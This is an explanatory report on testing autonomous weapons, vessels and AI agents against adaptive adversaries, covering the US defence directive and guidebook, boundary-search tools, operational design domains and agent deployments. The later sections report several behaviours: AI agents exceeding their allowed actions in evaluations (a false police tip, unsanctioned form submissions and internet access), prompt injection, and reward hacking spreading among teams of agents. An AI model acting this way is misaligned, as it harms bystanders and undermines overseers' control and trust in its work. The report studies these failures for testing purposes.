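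The directive's glossary does not define "adaptive adversary", but under the term's ordinary meaning, a trial against a target that follows a fixed script is not enough. The phrase "realistic and practicable" narrows the requirement. Testers have to judge which countermeasures a real enemy could manage, but they do not have to defeat the opponent in Arora and colleagues' theorem, who has unlimited memory and freedom.

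The directive also defines "failure" broadly, to include malfunctions, coding errors and human error as well as cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A weapon fooled by a decoy has therefore failed, whichever engineering team was responsible for decoys. In the civil scheme, whether anyone tests for the decoy can depend on which team is responsible for it.

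Under the same definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon that never fires does not qualify. Civil claims about safety alone do not require the system to complete its task. A driverless car that stopped whenever anyone came near might have an excellent accident record, but a person could keep it from reaching its destination by standing close to it.

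Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the first review, the officials check that the test plans cover possible adversary actions. At the second, they check that the tests assessed the weapon's performance under such actions, and that somebody will monitor changes in its environment, data and use.

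A modified weapon needs a new review if, among other things, the countermeasures expected from the enemy differ enough from those in the earlier approval to fall outside its scope. The approval therefore comes with a description of the enemy, somewhat as a driverless car comes with an ODD. If the enemy changes but the weapon does not, the directive relies on monitoring to show when more tests are needed.

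For systems that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. Testers can confirm this without predicting what the enemy will do next. Suppose the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 60 days, and each one works until engineers correct the software. If a correction takes 15 days, the weapon is vulnerable 25% of the time. If it takes three days, the weapon is vulnerable 5% of the time. The correction time must include testing, because the directive also requires checks that a change has not degraded critical safety features.

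Some operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The testing requirement still applies in both cases. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the harbour boat even if a navy owned it. The Department of Defense guidebook nevertheless recommends applying the directive's testing principles to all autonomous systems.

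### The order to revise the directive

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March 2026 that the directive was last updated in January 2023. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

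A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. No new edition had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language report on a *Washington Post* article. The 2023 wording on adaptive adversaries was therefore still in force then.

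A yearly review suits a changing enemy better than the decade-long gap between the first edition and the 2023 edition. More frequent review does not by itself improve the tests, though, and Gallego worries that haste will make them worse.

The department also wants to use evidence from combat. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, an official letter of 19 October 2026 announced that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts. Combat has a real adaptive adversary, which no test range can fully imitate. But the enemy learns about a weapon as it is used, so a success in March may be poor evidence of how the weapon will perform in June. Nobody controls the conditions of combat either, which makes results hard to compare. The letter refers to differences between operations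 in the Pacific and in Europe, and a drone that did well in one theatre may not be better than a drone that did badly in the other.

### Adversarial testing in the guidebook

The guidebook's chapter on adversarial testing describes how testers can use simulated enemy forces and adversarial AI to probe a system for weaknesses before there is a real opponent. They then work out how each weakness would affect the mission. They also test each layer of the system's defences, and repeat the process with different kinds of attack as they learn more about the system.

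For the harbour boat, one team might jam the satellite signal while a hired skipper crosses the boat's bow. If the boat can no longer tell where it is, the testers need to know whether it drifts into the shipping channel or only gets home late. To test the layers of defence, they could jam the satellite signal alone and check that the radar takes over, then interfere with the radar as well.

This testing should start during development. The guidebook lists early identification of necessary upgrades as one benefit, and it treats testing as a repeated cycle. It recommends continuing the attacks after the system enters service, because complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare.

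The guidebook's list of limits includes the cost of staff and equipment, and the wear from repeated attacks, which may require additional vehicles. The most serious limit is that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. An AI opponent can search more widely than a hired skipper, but it may learn to exploit errors in the simulator, for instance by turning a boat more sharply than any real hull could.

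The chapter does not specify how many attacks to try, how much the simulated enemy should know about the system, or when to stop. A boat could therefore be said to have "passed adversarial testing" after an afternoon against a skipper who had never seen it, or after three months against engineers who had read its source code. Readers of the test report need these details at least as much as the result.

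### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The guidebook lists "automated outlier search and boundary testing" as a separate practice. An example is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed for testing uncrewed military vehicles. RAPT searches for conditions that are difficult for the system, which can be as simple as an awkward current or a badly placed obstacle. The scenario does not need a hostile actor, despite the tool's name.

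RAPT treats the software as a black box and runs it through whole missions in simulation. It scores each run on mission-level results, such as whether the vehicle reached its goal. It uses the runs so far to estimate where a small change in conditions would change the system's type of performance, and it chooses the next runs near those boundaries. It then groups the scenarios by type of performance so that testers can pick the most informative ones for expensive trials with real vehicles.

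A search with one variable shows why this saves effort. Suppose a pleasure craft comes out from behind a quay at a fixed speed, and only its distance from the inspection boat varies, from 0 to 200 metres. The inspection boat always fails at 0 metres and always succeeds at 200. The tester runs the scenario at 100 metres, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the change from failure to success, and so on. After six runs, the tester knows the boundary to within 200/2⁶ ≈ 3 metres. Testing at evenly spaced distances would take 63 runs to reach the same precision.

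This halving works only if there is a single boundary and the boat does the same thing every time. With ten variables, the boundary is a surface that may have several separate pieces, so RAPT uses a statistical model to choose its runs.

If the boundary is at 40 metres, the port can keep the boat's route more than 40 metres from blind corners. A hostile skipper could also use that number, so a boundary search can reveal weaknesses before an enemy finds them. The search does not measure how long an enemy would take to find them. A hostile skipper would also react when the port moved the route, but the simulated pleasure craft does not. RAPT therefore cannot replace trials against an opponent who adapts, though it can suggest where that opponent should begin.

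### Whether to include adversaries in a safety claim

The main argument for leaving adversaries out of a safety claim is that the claim stays testable. The claim "fewer than one accident per million hours in ordinary daytime traffic" refers to conditions with measurable frequencies, and enough driving can refute it. If the maker adds "whatever an enemy may do", no amount of driving can confirm the claim, because the next enemy may try something new. Another argument concerns responsibility, since nobody expects a car maker to guarantee passengers' safety against a man with a rifle, and societies rely on police and courts to deal with him.

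But a testable claim can still be of little use. If the hostile skipper is in the harbour, an accident rate for days without him doesn't measure the risk the port faces. Excluding every hostile act also treats the man with the rifle and the teenager with the traffic cone alike, although using the cone takes almost no effort and the system's maker can do something about it.

A maker can include hostile people and keep the claim testable by stating limits on what they can do instead of what they want. Suppose the inspection boat travels at 3 metres a second and takes six seconds to stop, covering 9 metres. Other vessels in the harbour can travel at no more than 10 metres a second, so each covers at most 60 metres in that time. If the boat starts to stop whenever another vessel comes within 69 metres, it will be stationary before any contact, whether the other skipper is asleep, careless or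 trying to ram it. The port can test the stopping distance, the detection range and the top speed of local vessels separately, without knowing how many skippers are hostile.

The guidebook's chapter on formal verification describes how engineers prove mathematically that a system has a certain property in every state that the specification allows. The proof is only as reliable as the specification, and the guidebook warns that the method may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. In the harbour, the assumption about detection range fails if a vessel appears from behind a quay 30 metres away or if a skipper blinds the sensors.

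The 69-metre rule keeps the boat from running into anyone, but it also lets any skipper stop the boat by sailing close to it. The port therefore needs separate claims for safety and for completed patrols. It can base the safety claim largely on physical limits. For the patrol claim, it has to rely on dated results from trials against a described opponent, and accept that a better opponent may come along.

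### Checking that nobody hostile is present

A maker might try to avoid having to account for adversaries by writing "no hostile actors present" into the ODD. The SAE definition would allow this, since an ODD may require certain traffic features to be absent, and the wording quoted in DGITM (2022), a French government document on describing ODDs, leaves the list of restrictions open-ended. But the condition would be hard to monitor because no sensor measures intent.

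Software that looks for signs of hostility would raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because hostile people are so rare. Suppose one person in 100,000 near a driverless taxi means it harm, and a detector flags 90% of such people and 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A taxi that passes 1,000 people a day would leave its ODD about ten times a day. If its fallback is to stop, a prankster could stop it just by looking threatening.

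These figures also hold only if hostile people look the same from one month to the next. An attacker has good reason to look ordinary until the attack begins, and can change his appearance once he knows what the detector reacts to. The condition "no hostile actors present" can therefore be false for an hour before the vehicle has any evidence of it. Such a condition could hardly satisfy the Chinese rule that a driving system must continuously recognise every element of its permitted conditions.

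Other conditions are easier to check. A camera can detect somebody sitting on the bonnet, and a fleet operator can learn of a planned protest and keep its cars away, as Waymo did in Los Angeles after the fires. In a fenced depot, the condition might be that the gate is locked and everyone inside has a pass. A machine can check both, but an employee with a grudge would meet the condition. A vehicle can also often monitor the condition "no attack in progress", but this becomes false only once an attack has started, so the maker still has to decide what the vehicle does next.

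ASAM's concept paper on ODDs states that safe use depends on telling users a system's true capabilities and limitations, so that they do not misuse it. More information generally helps prevent careless misuse, but it can also help an adversary. If a leaflet explained that the harbour boat stops whenever a vessel comes within 69 metres, the hostile skipper would know exactly how close he has to get. The port could give the figure to the pilots and the harbour police and leave it out of the public notice, although a patient skipper could measure it himself in an afternoon.

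## Operating conditions of software agents

The operating conditions of an AI agent that browses the web, writes code or answers e-mail consist of software, data and other people's accounts, whereas the road standards describe a vehicle's physical surroundings. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that "AI agent" has no standard definition. It uses the term for large language models that act through tools and decide for themselves when to call a tool, which one to call and what inputs to give it. A tool can be a connection to another program, a command line or another agent.

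### What takes the place of roads and weather

Suppose the port buys such an agent to handle berth bookings. It reads skippers' e-mails, checks the berth timetable, looks up vessels on public websites and enters bookings in a database. Its conditions correspond roughly to those of the inspection boat:

| Inspection boat | Booking agent |
|---|---|
| Channels, quays and locks | The tools, files and databases it can reach |
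| Speed limits and closed zones | Permissions, such as "may create bookings but not cancel them" |
| Visibility | Data sources, and how complete and recent they are |
| Radio and satellite links | Network access |
| Other vessels | Other accounts, belonging to people, programs and other agents |

A restriction on an agent may be enforced technically or only stated as an instruction. If the agent's database account cannot delete records, the agent cannot cancel a booking. If the port has only told the agent not to cancel bookings, the agent may still cancel one by mistake. A test description should therefore record both what the port told the agent and what the software allows it to do.

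An agent's actual operating conditions can differ from those described to it without anybody noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the AI company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the company later widened it to about 481 million. The wider search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which suggests that the company had no complete record of which tests had been online.

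Some proposed lists of conditions are very coarse. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) groups agents' environments into digital operating systems, robotics and other specialised domains. The booking agent would stay in the same group even if the port gave it access to the payroll. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) lists four narrower constraints: time pressure, the authority to act, the volume of work, and how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. These are used there to choose an agent's design, but a tester could also use them, for example to check whether an agent that handles ten bookings a day correctly can handle a thousand on the morning of a regatta.

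The port can choose many of these conditions, unlike the weather. Twelve permissions that are each on or off give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, but the port only has to test the one it will use. It can't control public websites, whose owners may redesign a page the day after the test.

### Proposals for describing an agent's domain

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the operational design domain (ODD) from vehicles to AI systems in general, as a basis for assessing their risks in each particular application. It also considers the people involved with the system, whose roles are often unclear.

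For agents built on language models, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) defines the ODD as a certified subset of possible world states. Each state in this subset must be both physically feasible and legitimate. In the paper's example, a robot may be able to drive down a crowded hospital corridor at hours when hospital policy forbids it. Legitimacy matters at least as much for software, since an agent can often do things it isn't permitted to do. Outside the ODD no guarantee holds, and a fallback restricts the agent's plan or hands control to a person. Maintaining the guarantees when conditions drift from those at certification remains an open problem.

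*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) describes a domain by its entry conditions, invariants that must hold throughout, and exit conditions that specify who takes over, each with a required level of confidence. The same structure would suit the booking agent. The port might let the agent start on a request only if the agent is at least 95% sure that the e-mail comes from a registered skipper. While the agent handles the request, the berth timetable would have to be less than ten minutes old. If two skippers claimed the same berth, the agent would pass the request to a clerk.

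*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) proposes a "domain interface" that gives an AI system the technical, regulatory, institutional and normative constraints of its domain in a form it can use. The same constraints guide the system and are used to evaluate it. This saves work and keeps guidance and evaluation consistent, but a rule left out of the interface will be missing from both.

Experts usually write ODDs by hand, which becomes harder as systems become more complex. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving them from data instead, so that they capture dependencies experts overlooked and can change as new data arrive. Six months of logs would show which websites the booking agent visits and how often. But an ODD derived from logs alone could permit a mistake the agent makes repeatedly, because logs don't show what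 its owner meant it to do.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the domain with probabilities because listing every situation is impossible. These probabilities would supply the frequencies missing from Shakeri's sets. However, the paper uses "ODD" for the target environment itself, and so does not distinguish the conditions a system will meet (*T*) from those it was designed for (*O*).

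### Text planted to redirect an agent

The hostile skipper could attack the booking agent by e-mail. A language model receives both the port's instructions and the skipper's message as text, and it may follow an instruction in the message. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection, and it also works through web pages. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for software that lets Claude operate a web browser, therefore classifies all web page content as untrusted input.

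As with the magnetic mine in section 5, the decision-maker is the person who planted the text. That person can return to rewrite it, or leave it on a thousand pages without knowing which agents will read it or who runs them.

Benchmarks usually test how agents handle planted instructions in a simulated workplace of e-mails, files and accounts. The testers give the agent an ordinary task, hide an instruction for some other task in a document it has to read, and check afterwards which tasks it carried out. A useful report gives three figures: how often the agent completes its task without planted text, how often it completes its task with planted text, and how often it obeys that text. The third figure is not enough by itself, because an agent that refused all work would also never obey the planted text.

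Even a low rate of obedience may not protect the port. If each planted message works 1% of the time, independently of the others, a skipper who sends a hundred has a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of succeeding at least once. He may also learn from the agent's replies and write better messages. As in trials with a hired skipper, the report should therefore state how many attempts the attackers made.

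Anthropic's browser for Claude checks the agent's intended actions against the user's original request and blocks high-risk sites, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks*. The company acknowledges these protections cannot eliminate prompt injection. It advises users to start with trusted websites and to keep sensitive financial and medical information out of the browser.

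This advice is in effect an informal ODD, since it limits where the agent works and what data it handles. But "trusted website" is a poor attribute because strangers can write on many trusted sites, for instance in product reviews or comments. For testing, it matters more who can write on a page than who owns it.

### Bystanders in Anthropic's evaluations

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. In the tip, the model claimed to remember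 seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

The police were neutral towards the test. They ran the site for their own purposes and knew nothing about the agent. They had no influence on whether the agent completed its example task, so a list of the conditions that affect performance would have left them out, but the agent could affect them. The description "randomly selected web pages" omits the people who will act on forms submitted through some of those pages. Osborne and Hawkins' domain model includes whatever a system may have to interact with safely, and the description of a test on live websites similarly needs to include the people who receive what the agent sends.

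Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) also describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, some of them involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two further cases, both involving forms. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. In the other case, a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. A planner could have listed the relevant attributes beforehand: whether a form has a confirmation page, and whether the agent can still reach the real form if the practice copy fails.

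Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. For the false tip, this was partly luck, because the police system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, who called the delay unacceptable.

In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that it also dropped some public evaluations, took others offline and restricted its web tools. Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations*, it is also extending alignment training, which aims to make a model behave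 as its developers intend, beyond coding to web search and computer use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the company ended the test process behind the tip and added a validation step for future tests.

When Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking measures on the reported cases, they stopped every one. This is much weaker evidence about other cases, because the company already knew about these when it ran the test. Testing offline protects bystanders, but a stored copy of a website never changes and nobody answers messages sent through it, so the results may not hold on the live web, where customers use the agent. As a compromise, testers could let the agent read live pages but intercept whatever it tries to send and return a simulated reply.

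Knowing that a test is online isn't enough to protect bystanders. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents it had deliberately given internet access in a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, after a human reviewer on the code-sharing site GitHub rejected an agent's submission, the agent posted a public summary of its progress that invited other automated systems to continue. A separate agent later found the message and did so. AISI classed this as attempted prompt injection, so planted text may come from an agent under test.

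### How a teammate's accepted cheat spreads

Friendly agents can also lead each other into bad behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

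Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the fault, while cheating agents tailored their code to pass it.

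Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. (Most of the experiments, including this one, used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.) Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These groups may have differed in other ways, because the record depended on what each team had done so far. A later experiment removed this problem by planting records with a chosen number of accepted cheats:

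| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% cheating rate for gpt-5.6-luna is much higher than its 7% when working alone. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was absent. The wording of the instructions is therefore one of the most important conditions to include in a description of the test.

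Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the setting.

The teammates were friendly because they worked on the same problem for the same team, but that did not make their influence helpful. Although an agent has good reason to learn from a teammate's accepted work, doing so also spreads accepted cheats. Such a cheat showed the others a method that passed the check, and the "accepted" label suggested that the method was allowed. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents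 who then saw them still cheated.

Persuasion seems to have mattered little. When the cheater endorsed the cheat in a chat message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. The experiments also don't show that agents trust teammates more than strangers. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat, the cheating rate was no different when the cheat was attributed to an accepted teammate than when it had no source.

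A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat helped, but far less when the record showed that the automatic check had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

An agent's earlier experience is also an operating condition. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). A tester who starts every run with a new conversation would miss most of this effect.

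Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. No work carried a label. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating did not spread on the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

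This feedback complicates the formula for the success rate in use. The port can look up the share of busy days in its traffic records because the inspection boat doesn't determine how many pleasure craft go out. In a team of agents, every accepted cheat makes "accepted cheat in view" a more common condition. If 10% of jobs begin with one accepted cheat in the record and the rest with none, the figures for gpt-4.1 give a cheating rate of

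0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 86% = 16.7%.

If the share rises to 50%, the rate becomes 47.5%, even though the model is the same. Each of Vaid's tasks was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the numbers are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents with compatible goals fail to work together, as when two booking agents each leave a skipper's e-mail for the other to answer. Conflict happens when agents' goals clash. For example, two shipping companies' agents might both make provisional bookings for every free berth, leaving none for anyone else. Collusion is cooperation that harms others,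 such as agents for rival marinas keeping prices high.

A description should specify whom a decision-maker is friendly to. The marinas' agents, for example, help each other with their tasks by colluding, which harms the skippers who pay. A test that scored only how well agents cooperate would rate this collusion as a success.

Vaid's teams don't fit neatly into any of the three. The agents shared a task, did not work against each other, and needed no agreement to copy a cheat from their neighbours. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, and one of them, network effects, better describes how the cheat spread. A tester looking only for hostile agents or secret agreements would miss it.

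### Whether a general-purpose agent has a bounded domain

One could object that an ODD makes sense for a motorway mode but not for an agent that accepts whatever task its user types. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones by the range of tasks they support, and classifies the coding agent Claude Code as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. If its maker specified the ODD as "anything a person can do at a computer", the gap *T* \ *O* would be empty by definition, and a tester would learn nothing from the ODD.

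The usual reply is that each deployment has a domain even if the model does not. The port's booking agent may run on the same model as a coding agent, but it can use only the tools the port has connected. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* compares this with aviation, where regulators certify an aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle for every domain. On this view, the port should ask for evidence about an agent that handles bookings with these permissions, and give less weight to the model's general test scores.

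A deployment's boundary is useful only if someone has defined it and something enforces it. The reply is convincing for the booking agent because technical barriers enforce most of its boundary. It is weaker for an agent with a command line and open internet access, whose boundary may consist mainly of instructions. The deployment in the evaluation that produced the false police tip had a written list of forbidden actions, but the list didn't limit whom the agent could contact.

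Limiting what an agent can send or change is easier than predicting everything it may read. The port could let the booking agent read any public web page but send messages only to registered skippers. The agent could not then send a tip to the police. Planted text might still mislead the agent about a vessel's length, so a clerk would have to check the figure before assigning a narrow berth.

Describing each deployment separately also creates a lot of work. A model's maker can't test it with every customer's tools, and a small port may have nobody who can design such tests. The maker could publish results for conditions that many customers share, such as whether the model works alone or in a team, and whether it encounters planted text. The port would then only have to test what is specific to its deployment, such as the berth database, and repeat those tests when the maker replaces the model.

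## Gaps in the shared vocabulary and what they do to testing

A maker can publish test results for conditions that many customers share, but customers can use the results only if they understand the description of those conditions as the maker meant it. Testers still lack agreed words for much of what surrounds an autonomous system. A 2019 US defence workshop on testing such systems took up the problem, and its August 2020 report listed a taxonomy with a lexicon and an ontology as follow-on work.

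A lexicon defines words. A taxonomy sorts the things those words name into classes, and an ontology also records how those things relate, usually in a form that a program can check. For the harbour, a lexicon would define "ferry" and "vessel", a taxonomy would place ferries among the vessels, and an ontology could add that every vessel under way has a decision-maker in control. A program could then flag a test scenario that has a ferry crossing the harbour but doesn't specify how its captain behaves.

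### What followed the workshop

DTE&A, the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, lists a further workshop in 2022 and sponsors a continuing effort to gather lessons and best practices from the armed forces, NASA, NIST, industry and universities. STAT COE (2021), a report on requirements and measures by the statisticians who lead that effort, defines "autonomous defense system". It also notes that testers have no historical measures for requirements such as perception, reasoning and planning.

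The closest thing to the proposed lexicon is the glossary in the Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025. According to its preface, "a lexicon must be established", and the entries are definitions in current use rather than permanent facts. More than half of the 58 entries explain machine learning terms, such as "gradient descent" and "overfitting". None defines "environment", "scenario", "coverage", "operational domain" or "adversary".

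Four of the entries nevertheless use the word "environment". In the entry on live, virtual and constructive testing, it means natural surroundings in one sentence and a simulated world in the next. In the entry on reinforcement learning, it means whatever a learning program acts in, which in that field often includes the other players. The entry on validation calls for "the most realistic environment achievable". A tester can't tell from that phrase whether a realistic environment for the harbour boat has to include the hostile skipper.

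The guidebook's introduction describes future systems that act independently "in operational environments". Its conclusion repeats the sentence almost word for word, but with "in contested environments". The glossary defines neither phrase, so it is unclear whether the department expects opposition wherever it operates or the guidebook uses the two phrases interchangeably.

Readers can also misunderstand words that the glossary does define. Validation data are examples that developers use to adjust a machine-learning model during training, not data from validating a finished system. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that a boat's vision software "performed well in validation" before anyone had tested the boat on the water.

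The entry for "inference" handles this kind of problem better by giving one meaning for machine learning and another for statistics, each labeled with its field. The same treatment would have worked for "environment".

### Requirements that leave out the circumstances

Gaps in the shared vocabulary cause trouble as soon as somebody writes a requirement. The Department of Defense explains that, in theory, a set of requirements should be enough for an outside company to build an acceptable system and for an independent team to design the tests. This is manageable for hardware, power and communications but often fails for autonomous behaviour. An action that is right in some circumstances may be wrong in others, so complete requirements have to specify the circumstances as well as the actions.

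The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must avoid objects in its workspace while grasping a tool. Engineers who know little about autonomy may write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which are incompatible because the tool is an object. If they instead list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit anything the list omits. Or they may delete every requirement that seems untestable and keep only a general statement, too vague for the designer to work out what the arm needs to do.

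The port could make all of these mistakes. "Stay 69 metres from every vessel" conflicts with "photograph the moorings", because vessels are moored there. A list of registered vessels would leave out a borrowed dinghy. "Operate in a contested environment" is too general, because a designer could satisfy it in several ways that have little in common.

Human crews used to make up for such omissions. The concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use a system, traditionally leaves many assumptions unstated because its human readers can infer them. A harbour pilot knows without being told that a person clinging to a capsized dinghy matters more than the day's photographs, but the designers and testers of an autonomous boat need that priority in writing.

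Restricting the conditions makes a requirement easier to write, but according to the guidebook, the requirement may then be inadequate. For example, the port could require success only in calm water, by day, with no other vessel in sight. Testers could check that quickly, but they would learn little about whether the system can carry out the patrols the port needs.

The guidebook's remedies include documenting the assumed operational constraints, checking requirements for internal conflicts, and using ontologies to make both jobs easier. It recommends a 2024 IEEE standard for representing robot tasks, but notes that the standards under development describe only simple task structures.

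### Projects that supply definitions

Leahy and colleagues want researchers to formalise the operational design domain for more kinds of autonomous system. Roads are relatively structured, and the situations a robot meets in somebody's home vary in different ways. They also suggest widening "environment" to include the legal, ethical and social factors in a decision, and call the result the system's context. For a care robot, the context might include whether a patient has agreed to let a relative hear a diagnosis. They caution that describing this context may require very different techniques from describing a room.

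The co-authors' group had been working on the problem for some time. Two of them, Michael Fisher and Signe Redfield, spoke at a 2018 workshop on verifying autonomous systems. The workshop's aim was to assemble the available tools into one process and see what was missing. Its agenda, published by Robotistry, began with an overview of task ontologies.

Most projects that have produced definitions concentrate on the machine. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) breaks down the technology by function so that the agency can assess its workforce, its technology and the state of the art. The European Defence Agency argues for a common taxonomy built around "autonomy as a function", which would rate the level of autonomy of each of a system's functions. A boat might then be rated highly autonomous in steering but barely autonomous in choosing what to photograph. Neither purpose requires a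 detailed description of the system's environment.

Definitions can spread between organisations when they serve the same need. The Department of Defense guidebook took its definition of autonomy from a NASA presentation, and the definition matches the one in NASA's taxonomy word for word. There was no equally convenient definition of "environment" to borrow.

IEEE's ontology for autonomous robotics extends an earlier one for general robotics and automation. Engineers can use it to describe designs and architectures unambiguously, or as a guideline for building robots that work in various environments. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends IEEE's ontological standards for recording assumptions and deployment conditions. These standards can give such records a common form, but testers would still have to decide which attributes of a particular harbour to include.

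That choice limits the tests that software can generate. *Verifying autonomous systems using ontology based testing* (2020), a keynote at the IWCT workshop on combinatorial testing, described how to turn an ontology of the surroundings into inputs for a program that generates combinations of values. If the harbour's ontology contains visibility, light and traffic, the program can cover every pair of their values. It can't generate a test in which a skipper has read the patrol schedule, because the ontology doesn't represent what a skipper knows. Every test set the program generates from this ontology will have the same gap, even though coverage can still be 100%.

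In SAE's *Developing Knowledge and Understanding for Autonomous Systems for Analysis and Assessment Events* (2019), a US Army analysis centre described how difficult it is to complete such an ontology. The centre named the dynamic environment as the main challenge and held that test methods have to include all aspects of it. As with an ODD, a description can be complete only relative to an agreed list, so testers must again ask who writes the list.

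Road-vehicle engineers have the opposite problem, with several lists to choose from. Shakeri cites a taxonomy of basic terms from the University of Waterloo (2018), the AVSC lexicon (2020) and an ontology meant to reconcile ODDs with scenario-based testing (2022). The ISO standard and OpenODD came later. For general terms, the European project FAME runs an online glossary that gives a "current consensus" definition and its source. According to FAME's *Testing* (2024), which takes its wording from ISO 26262, testing includes checking that the requirements themselves are suitable in the given context. The Department of Defense glossary defines test and evaluation as a comparison against requirements and puts operational need under validation. Two teams could therefore both finish "testing" the harbour boat when only one had checked whether a requirement written for calm water suits a rough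 harbour.

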